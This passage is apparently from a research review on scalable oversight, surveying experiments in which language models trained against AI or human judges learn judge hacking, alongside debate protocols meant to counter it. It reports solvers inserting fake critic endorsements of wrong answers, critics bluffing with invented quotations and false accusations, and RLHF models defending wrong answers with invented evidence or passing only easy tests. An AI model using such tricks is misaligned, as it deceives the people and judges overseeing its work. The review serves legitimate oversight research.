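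Even if preemptive rebuttals persuade a judge only slightly more often, they can spread quickly during training. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers contain them, and the judge accepts 54% of those answers and 46% of the rest, like the readers in the earlier example about refutational messages. If each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to how often the judge accepts them, the share with preemptive rebuttals reaches 73% after 20 rounds and 93% after 30. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they amplify small advantages in much the same way.

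Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. Models trained against a judge with no opponent often learn to do this. Adding a critic can help, but critics can learn to hack the judge too. In most of these experiments the judge is another language model, and apparently no one has counted how often the trained models use preemptive rebuttal.

### A solver with no opponent

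Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the scores. The solver was in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one.

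The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers had the true answers but used them only for measurement. They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepted, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejected, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN is the number of right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores about 0. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure does not reward a judge for accepting every answer when most are right.

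When the solver trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to sound authoritative, rely on shortcuts and sometimes declare a problem flawed. It also began to add commentary in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of outputs contained this commentary, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

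One published example is a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come next, which gives 128. It followed its solution with a checklist in the critic's name that approved every step, including the false assumption about letter 9, and the judge accepted the answer.

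### How close this comes to preemptive rebuttal

The solver wrote its opponent's part as well as its own, as a speaker does in preemptive rebuttal, and it also wrote the judge's. Like the Mercury consultant, its invented critic went over points that seemed safe and never raised the decisive objection.

However, the invented critic raised no objections, so the trick is closer to a fake endorsement than to a preemptive rebuttal. It may also depend on the judge being a language model, which receives its instructions and the solution as one stretch of text and may misattribute parts of it. A person could see that the solver had written the critic's words too. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence that training produces preemptive rebuttal, and even weaker evidence that people would be misled by it.

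The researchers probably encouraged the behaviour by, in effect, asking the solver to anticipate objections. They told it to prepare for an opponent who would look for any error, even in the runs that had no opponent. They also told the judge that an absent critic would win if the answer was wrong. An honest solver would respond by checking its weak points, but training rewarded the solver for writing that somebody had checked them. Asking a solver to anticipate objections therefore does not guarantee that it will do so honestly when only the judge's approval counts.

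Kenton and colleagues also found that rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards based on true answers did, which suggests that persuasive habits could spread easily between subjects. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model can likewise use preemptive rebuttal on almost any question.

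### Adding a critic

In a second version, a critic read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. One model learned both roles. If the solver got a share r of the votes, the critic got 1 − r.

With a real critic present, the solver did not develop the same hacking behaviours, although it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

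| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only 2 points. Staying near the peak is more useful, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. The comparison also rests on few runs: three without a critic, four with one and a single run on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that training with a critic reached the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

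One transcript from these runs contains an honest preemptive rebuttal. The problem asks when three expressions form a geometric sequence, and the usual test for this can mislead if the first term is zero. The solver raised that case and showed that it gave no further solutions. The critic unfairly attacked this passage as self-contradictory. The judge rejected the critique because it could work through the algebra and check the solver's claim.

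Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims, and also to quibble about wording, such as whether a number had to be real. The reward shaped behaviour more than the instructions did. The critic ended up behaving the same way whether the researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. Similarly, when they told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to a similar peak.

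The researchers also tried two ways to make the judge harder to fool without using a critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

### Critics also learn to hack the judge

The critic helped only because the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers restrict the players.

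The limits have a drawback, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. They also applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to the original solution, so a solver could answer ten objections in advance and the critic would have room to deal with only a few. This could matter a great deal if the omitted objection were hard to explain, though it wouldn't in the Mercury example, where naming the atmosphere of Venus takes one sentence.

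Even with limits, critics used bold text, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against the solver. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is partly acceptable because they would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, and accept that the critic may lie. Their argument makes sense if the aim is to train a better solver, but the critic's behaviour is less acceptable if somebody has to rely on the judge's verdict.

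An honest critic may also find it hard to persuade the judge. In another experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for doing so, but it improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to sway.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

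Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The solver quickly learned to exploit this judge when there was no critic. Adding a critic improved the judge's performance, but the judge was still easily swayed, and the critic learned to bluff by making up quotations or falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem.

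Letting the solver reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable. The solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The weakened judge also focused more on the mathematics, even though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, the extra reply gave no advantage.

A solver that can reply later has less need for preemptive rebuttal, but the experiment did not measure whether solvers anticipated fewer objections when they knew they would get a reply.

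The debater who speaks last may also have an advantage. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on easier mathematics problems. The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly without good grounds, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to approve of the solution at first and attack it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

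The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, yet the judge stayed reliable, so speaking last can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's solver could already solve most of its problems before training, and suggest that Wells's team restricted its reasoning for this reason. The strict word limits in Kenton's experiment may matter as much, since without them Kenton's critic also hacked the judge.

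The experiments still give conflicting results about the consequences. In Kenton's runs without word limits, the solver's accuracy collapsed, while Wells's solver kept improving as its judge got worse. A solver can keep improving if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but the solver still wins twice as often when it is right. That advantage may disappear if the critic wins almost every time.

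### Selecting the best of many arguments

Training is expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated it by generating many arguments and selecting the ones the judge liked best. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of roughly $500. If n random draws from N solutions compete, the chance that the solution ranked r from the bottom wins is

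(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

Drawing one of 50 solutions at random gives a 2% chance of selecting the judge's favourite. Drawing ten times with replacement and keeping the solution the judge likes most raises that chance to 18%. Increasing the number of draws, n, imitates stronger training.

In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the judge was a smaller open-weight model. The 28 questions came from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions only by the judge's approval raised approval but lowered accuracy. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so optimising against a judge doesn't always cause hacking.

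Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on the programming questions and the proofs. Adding a reply raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting the critiques that most damaged a solution made almost no difference. These results appear to conflict with Kenton's finding that critics without training helped little or not at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is also relevant to when an untrained critic is enough. However, selecting from 50 samples is weaker than full training and can't produce a trick that isn't in any of the samples. The researchers also note that their method can't show habits spreading from one question to another, which is how a universal trick would develop.

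One of Arcadia Alignment's transcripts shows how a specific objection can persuade a judge even when its details are wrong. A program used a formula to predict how many random moves a walker needs to visit every point on a tree. In one critique, the critic tried several cases, concluded that the formula matched all of them, and still insisted that it was wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another critique, the critic claimed that for a tree with two branches, each one step long, the formula gives 6 but the correct answer is 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does fail for that tree, but the correct answer is 5, because the walker reaches one end in one move and then needs four more on average to reach the other.

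The judge reached the right verdict but apparently didn't check the number. A critic could probably have convinced the judge that a correct program was wrong by inventing a counterexample. A solver could exploit the same weakness in advance by listing test cases it claims to have passed.

### Errors that fool several judges

If a trained model's tricks work only on the judge it trained against, they may pose little risk to people. The evidence is mixed. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. To leave room for mistakes, Zhou made the model answer without lengthy reasoning, so it got only about 20% right. After training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy barely changed.

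Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. In the most favourable of three runs, a panel that required approval from three different models still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The persuasive answers were shorter on average, no more elaborate, and cleanly laid out, but they contained arithmetic mistakes.

The gap between approval and accuracy equals

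(1 − a)f − am

where a is the solver's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − a. A model that is right 95% of the time can mislead a judge on at most 5% of questions, but one that is right 20% of the time can do so on 80%. Judge hacking can therefore do the most damage on questions that are hard for the solver as well as the judge.

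When told to recompute each answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut that to about 1%. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems. On programming questions, the smallest judge did worse after committing to its own solutions, which were mostly wrong. The judge in the astronomy example might likewise write "Mercury" first and then accept the consultant's answer because it matched.

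An older experiment suggests that training with an opponent produces arguments that work on more than one judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), debaters and consultants argued about stories the judge had not read. Across successive versions of the debater, success with one judge had a correlation of 0.98 with success with another. For the consultant, the correlation was only 0.51, so it seems to have learned tricks suited to its own judge. This fits poorly with Zhou's result, but the tasks differed and Zhou's model chose its own answers.

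Arnesen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo, before any extra training, sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They corrected this by training the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Human judges showed the same problem in Rahman's COVID-19 consultancies, where they sided with the consultant about 74% of the time.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, but training the consultants did not. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

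Refutation added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. It was also just as accurate when debaters could not reply to each other. Either the debaters refuted each other poorly or the judge paid little attention to the refutations. The debaters had only eight billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models refute objections.

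### People who rated trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge the answers of models trained to win human approval. They used automatic stand-ins for human ratings during training. They asked 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages within three minutes, and ten students to judge computer programs within ten minutes. The readers had access to the passage, and the students could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

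| Task and source of the reward | People's error rate before and after training | Wrong answers accepted before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitating ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, imitating general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people approved of the models' work more often after training, although it was hardly any more accurate. In the reading task, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wen and colleagues do not report whether the models raised and answered objections.

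The programming results closely parallel selective rebuttal, in which an argument answers the objections a reader is likely to think of but not the more important ones. The students judging the programs usually tested them on a few simple cases and looked for familiar mistakes. After training, faulty programs contained fewer of those mistakes and often passed every test the student wrote, but failed on harder cases. This is unsurprising, since the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

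These figures need strong caution. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. In the blog version, they say they don't question the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

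People still misjudged these answers more often, but the bugs make it doubtful that ordinary training would have produced such answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can miss polished errors than that approval-based training usually creates them.

### From model judges to people

Model judges let researchers collect huge numbers of verdicts and see which habits a reward encourages, but they are a poor guide to how strongly those habits would affect people. A person is unlikely to mistake a solver's writing for the judge's own, and may find capital letters and accusations off-putting. However, Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their mistakes but did not help weaker AI models, so a weak model judge may understate how much a person would gain from hearing an opponent.

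People and automatic judges share some weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the automatic reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. A model that learned to exploit that reward could therefore also learn to mislead people, even without interacting with them during training.

These model judges also mostly stayed fixed while the models arguing to them kept learning, whereas people can become more suspicious with experience, as the quiz takers did with Claude.

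Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect model judges to provide much of the feedback in future training, because a single attempt at a long task can take millions of tokens, too many for people to review quickly. People would design the rules and audit the results. A model could learn preemptive rebuttal from a model judge's feedback and later use it on the people who read its answers. Whether preemptive rebuttal would mislead those people depends on how far they share the judge's weaknesses to it, and nobody seems to have measured that.

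## Comparing judging protocols

Preemptive rebuttal suits a speaker who chooses the objections, answers them before anyone else speaks, has plenty of space and faces a judge who only reads. A judging protocol can change any of these conditions. The best-supported change is adding a critic that examines the answer independently. However, most of the evidence for this comes from model judges, and the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. Telling judges to be more sceptical or giving them a checklist has worked less well, and several promising ideas are still only proposals.

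### Self-defence or an independent critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model called the proposer solved a problem, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. They compared four formats:

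- Answer alone: the judge saw only the problem and the solution.
- Self-defence: the proposer also argued for its solution, with no opponent.
- Critic's opening: a critic read the solution, decided whether to agree or disagree with it, and gave its reasons.
- Full debate: the proposer and critic then exchanged two rounds of speeches.

The proposer always defended its own solution, so self-defence here is open consultancy. Nobody told it to defend an answer it thought was wrong. So the results show how persuasive a system can be when it is mistaken, and a system trying to deceive might be more persuasive.

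The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of these two figures:

F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

As before, TP and TN count correct verdicts, FP counts wrongful acceptances and FN counts wrongful rejections. If 61% of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

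Full debate beat self-defence for three of the five model pairs. The gain was 14.0 points for the Gemini pair and 15.7 for the Claude pair, both on puzzles. It was also 14.0 for the larger Qwen pair on programming, but fell to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The smaller Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair showed no clear gain, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

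Adding a second one-sided argument did not substitute for a critic. On programming, the researchers gave the judge two proposers, each defending its own solution without seeing the other's. Macro-F1 did not clearly change for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

### How self-defence affects the judge

Self-defence is the format closest to preemptive rebuttal, because the proposer decides what to discuss and nobody replies. The table shows the share of all cases in which the judge accepted a wrong solution.

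| Proposer and judge | Task | Answer alone | Self-defence | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3% | 18.3% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0% | 27.7% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
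| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 11.3% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 14.9% |

The Claude pair shows the largest effect. About 40% of the proposer's solutions were wrong. The judge accepted roughly 41% of these wrong solutions when it saw only the answer, and 70% when the proposer defended them.

Self-defence also helped the Claude judge recognise good solutions. Wrongful rejections fell from 21.0% of all cases to 2.5%, so overall accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. Macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.621 to 0.615. A single overall score can therefore fail to reflect a large increase in wrong answers that a judge accepts.

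On programming, self-defence changed wrongful acceptance by no more than 2 points in either direction. Perhaps a judge can check a program against the problem more easily than it can find the rule behind a puzzle.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account of the same research, adds competition mathematics, where self-defence lowered macro-F1 by 7 to 11 points on all three pairs tested. For the gpt-oss pair, the answer alone scored 0.750, self-defence 0.682 and full debate 0.746, so debate's gain over self-defence only made up for the damage self-defence had done. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic did improve on the answer alone, with its opening scoring 0.709 against 0.641.

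None of these experiments measured how often the proposers raised and answered objections. Self-defence also includes explanations, examples and repetition, so its effect can't be credited to preemptive rebuttal alone.

### When a critic helps

The proposer's argument often determined what the judge checked. In 89% to 100% of wrongful acceptances on puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and tested the solution only against that rule. In 35% to 70% of those on programming, the judge ran only test cases that the proposer or critic had already published. A selective rebuttal could similarly influence a judge by suggesting which doubts are worth checking.

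One puzzle shows how a critic can change this. The proposer claimed that the answer was four copies of the input grid, two of them flipped. In the self-defence version, the judge confirmed the rows the proposer had gone through and accepted a solution with 165 wrong cells. In the debate, the critic objected to the repeated input and then dropped the objection. The judge still checked the objection against the example grids and rejected the solution.

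In one programming problem, the program had to decide whether a tree with n points could have a requested sum of subtree sizes. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program ruled out only sums below n. A judge that saw only the answer reran the problem's examples and one trivial case, found that they all passed and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a tree with three points, got a sum of 5 and saw that the program would wrongly accept smaller sums.

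According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helps only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can when the judge sees the answer alone, and if the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge did its own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it.

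Five pairs are too few to show that this holds generally, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell which condition matters more. A language model labelled the judges' behaviour, and no person checked a sample of its labels.

The gpt-oss judge sometimes ignored a good objection. In one example, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The critic identified this input but misreported what the program would print. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

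A critic can also mislead a judge that relies on it. Critics endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all cases. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, so some of this drop would happen even without the critic's influence. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. The judge and critic came from the same model family, so they may also have missed the same mistakes.

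A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that, because the critic is free to agree, the protocol is closer to a way of organising grading than to debate. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their critic was not adversarial, but reported that plain accuracy was also 8 to 11 points higher in debate than in self-defence on the three pairs that benefited.

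The objection matters for oversight because a critic rewarded only for winning might invent faults. Using a cooperative critic is a better way to test whether independent checking helps than whether debate stays reliable when both sides want to win.

Debate helped less when the judge was stronger. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen judge with a model as strong as the proposer, debate's lead over self-defence fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge was better at assessing solutions without help. That helps with ordinary grading, but the most important cases for oversight are those where no available judge is as capable as the system.

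### Who speaks when

A critic who speaks after the proposer can respond to what the proposer wrote. A debate can give this advantage to both sides or only one. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads each of the first speaker's speeches before replying. Over three rounds, the second speaker can answer three speeches and the first speaker only two, and nobody answers the final speech. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's speech, then read both speeches before the next round, so over three rounds each side can answer two speeches.

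Carro, Mester and colleagues compared these formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), before their work with human judges. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

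In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six match-ups between models. Each match-up produced 290 verdicts, so an unbiased judge would pick the second speaker about 145 times, and more than about 162 would be unlikely by chance. The experiment can't show whether this made the judge less accurate, because the questions had no right answers. The judge also tended to pick the same answer to a question whichever model argued for it, so its leanings probably mattered more than the order.

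The human judges in Liu's detective debates seemed to favour the first speaker instead. These results may not conflict, because Liu's debaters replied to a fixed summary of the opposing case, so speaking second gave them no extra chance to answer what the other side had written. The two studies also used different kinds of judges and questions, so neither result supports a general rule about whether it is better to speak first or second.

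Simultaneous turns remove the extra reply, and organisers can show the two speeches in either order because neither responds to the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* made two versions of each of 100 debates this way. If half the judges see each order, any advantage from speaking first cancels out in the average. It still affects each judge, so swapping the order protects an experiment better than it protects one person's decision. Elasky and colleagues always showed the critic's speech after the proposer's when both wrote at once, so some of their critic's influence might come from its position.

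Debaters who write their openings simultaneously have to guess what the other side will argue, which encourages preemptive rebuttal. If the rebuttal is selective, the opponent can correct it in the next round. In the final round, however, a debater can raise and dismiss a new objection without risk of a reply. Organisers could forbid new objections in that round, but someone would then have to decide what counts as new.

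### Questions and cross-examination

An opponent could ask a debater directly about a missing objection instead of waiting for a speech. But in their early physics debates, which people argued in free text, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could easily dodge an ordinary question by pretending not to understand it, calling it too vague or asking a new one. Judges also struggled to keep track of which points a debater had answered. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes of reading, but the debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

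Barnes and Christiano then made debaters break their arguments into short claims that an opponent could dispute one at a time. Dishonest debaters used ambiguity to avoid being caught. Suppose a debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four. The debater supports this with two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Both answers sound fine, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

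Their remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a separate copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later debate, and can then quote the answer to the judge. The opponent would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the opponent can attack how the debater added the two ranges. If it says no, the claim about two primes is false. The copies can't communicate, so a debater that changes its meaning to suit each challenge risks contradicting itself. In theory, with perfect play, cross-examination extends the questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and is probably larger.

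Cross-examination could also help against selective rebuttal. An opponent could ask a copy of the Mercury debater how hot the surface of Venus gets. If the copy says 465 °C, the case for Mercury fails. If it gives a lower figure, the opponent has a false statement to attack. But the opponent has to know to ask about Venus, and two copies that tell the same lie will not contradict each other.

Barnes and Christiano thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they were refining their rules through internal trials and had moved away from statistical comparisons, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Cross-examination is difficult to test properly with human debaters. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the method relies on snapshots of a debater's mental state, which researchers can't fully reproduce with people. A partner could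 answer from the debater's earlier notes, but even two honest partners might answer an obscure question differently. AI systems are easy to copy, so researchers could test cross-examination with AI debaters and human judges.

The same agenda notes that later human experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, did not use cross-examination. It lists prover-estimator debate as another protocol that nobody has tested with people.

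Letting the judge ask the questions is simpler, but the results are discouraging. Carro's human judges could question the consultant but became no more accurate. In preliminary runs for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, questions from a model judge made no significant difference either. Recchia and colleagues examined 399 conversations in which people used a language model to answer factual questions. People wrote an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. This suggests that people can ask a lot without finding the mistake. It doesn't show that asking more does harm, because hard questions probably prompt longer conversations.

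### How much each side may say

Irving and colleagues originally proposed that debaters make short statements up to a limit. Limiting the proposer should weaken one-sided argument by leaving less room for favourable points and answers to easy objections. Limits on critics matter too, since the critics in Kenton's study overwhelmed their judge when they could write as much as they liked.

But tight character limits make ambiguity worse. Barnes and Christiano's debaters had about 250 characters for each claim, which was often too little to define a difficult idea. In a physics question about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the whole object or only the ice. The answer depended on which meaning was used, and a dishonest debater could switch between them. An honest opponent then had to use some of their 250 characters to explain the switch.

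Another way to limit debate is to cut the number of rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing all the rebuttal speeches did not measurably change the judge's overall score. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the critic's opening. A debate cost between a quarter and a half as much when it stopped after the opening. A critic that has found the decisive fault can usually name it in one speech.

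With extra speeches, the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed 104 of its verdicts on programs from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way. It accepted more wrong programs but rejected fewer right ones, so its overall score hardly changed. On mathematics, the two kinds of mistake did not balance, and its macro-F1 was 5 points lower. If human judges struggle with a subject as much as this model did, giving the proposer more chances to reply could be risky.

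In these experiments, judges evaluated models that were not being trained against them. Rebuttals may still be useful during training, when debaters learn from the replies they expect. Kenton's weakened judge, for example, became more reliable when the solver could answer the critic.

The simplest way to prevent preemptive rebuttal would be to show the judge the proposer's answer without any defence, followed by a critic's opening argument. This is easy when the answer is a program or a completed puzzle grid, because the solution is separate from the argument for it. It is harder for a question such as whether an experiment supports a conclusion, where the answer consists largely of argument.

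### Listing objections and considering the opposite

When there is no capable critic, the judge has to do some of the critic's work. The judge could list objections before reading the argument and then see how well the system answers them. This might help because, in the ten-objection example, three good answers were much stronger evidence when the objections were drawn at random than when the advocate chose them.

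A layperson will tend to list familiar objections, and a persuasive system will have prepared for those. A judge who has forgotten about the atmosphere of Venus won't list it. But writing the list before seeing the argument would at least stop the system's objections from crowding out the judge's own. Apparently nobody has tested this with human judges of AI arguments.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a related instruction on people who already held strong views about capital punishment. Before assessing evidence on the subject, some were told to be fair and unbiased, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction corrected people's bias more than the first.

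The judge in the astronomy example could ask, "If Mercury were not the hottest planet, which of these statements would be false?" Almost none would be, because Mercury would still be closest to the Sun, small, and over 400 °C by day. So the judge could work out that the passage is weak evidence without knowing about Venus. This question seems more promising than asking what objection is missing, though the judge still wouldn't know the right answer. The experiment in which it worked used people who already had opinions, so judges new to a subject may respond differently.

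### Checklists and quotations

In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich argued that trial judges rely too much on intuition and suggested checklists as one way to make them deliberate. Recchia and colleagues tested a similar aid in their experiment with freelancers. Each person spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 answers from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

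The list didn't help, as people with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Those with the list moved towards GPT-4's answer a little less than those without it when the answer was right, and by about the same amount when it was wrong.

The quality of the questions was part of the problem. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 answers that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%. Some people treated the list as a test that the answer could pass. One wrote that the research turned up "no information which specifically disputed the answer", and concluded that the AI must be right.

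This failure closely resembles selective rebuttal, because the system that gave the answer also chose what people should check. GPT-4's questions could easily miss whatever its answer had missed, even with no intent to mislead. A checklist from an independent expert might work better, so the result is stronger evidence against letting a system write its own checklist than against checklists in general.

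Software can do the narrower task of checking quotations. In the story experiments by Michael and Khan, an automatic check told judges whether a quoted passage appeared in the text. This prevents invented quotations, but a debater can still choose genuine ones that give a false impression. For example, a debater could support every fact in the Mercury passage with a verified quotation.

The story experiments also can't show how much the check contributed, because they differ from other debates in several ways. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the source text. This suggests much of the benefit comes from debaters finding relevant evidence for judges who can't read the text.

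### Warning the judge

The researchers originally instructed the model judges in that experiment to treat the proposer's defence as biased, work through an example independently, demand a specific failing case before calling a program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They later removed all four instructions.

Removing them raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 by 8.5 points when it saw the answer alone and by 8.2 points when the proposer defended the answer, but hardly changed it when there was a critic. Removing them lowered the gpt-oss judge's score by 2 to 7 points, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software couldn't read. Since the researchers removed everything together, we can't tell what effect the warning about bias had by itself.

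Pressure to find a fault can lead a judge to invent one. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly concluded that a program worked, but the Qwen judge overruled them. It claimed that one line would corrupt the data, when the line just above it prevented that.

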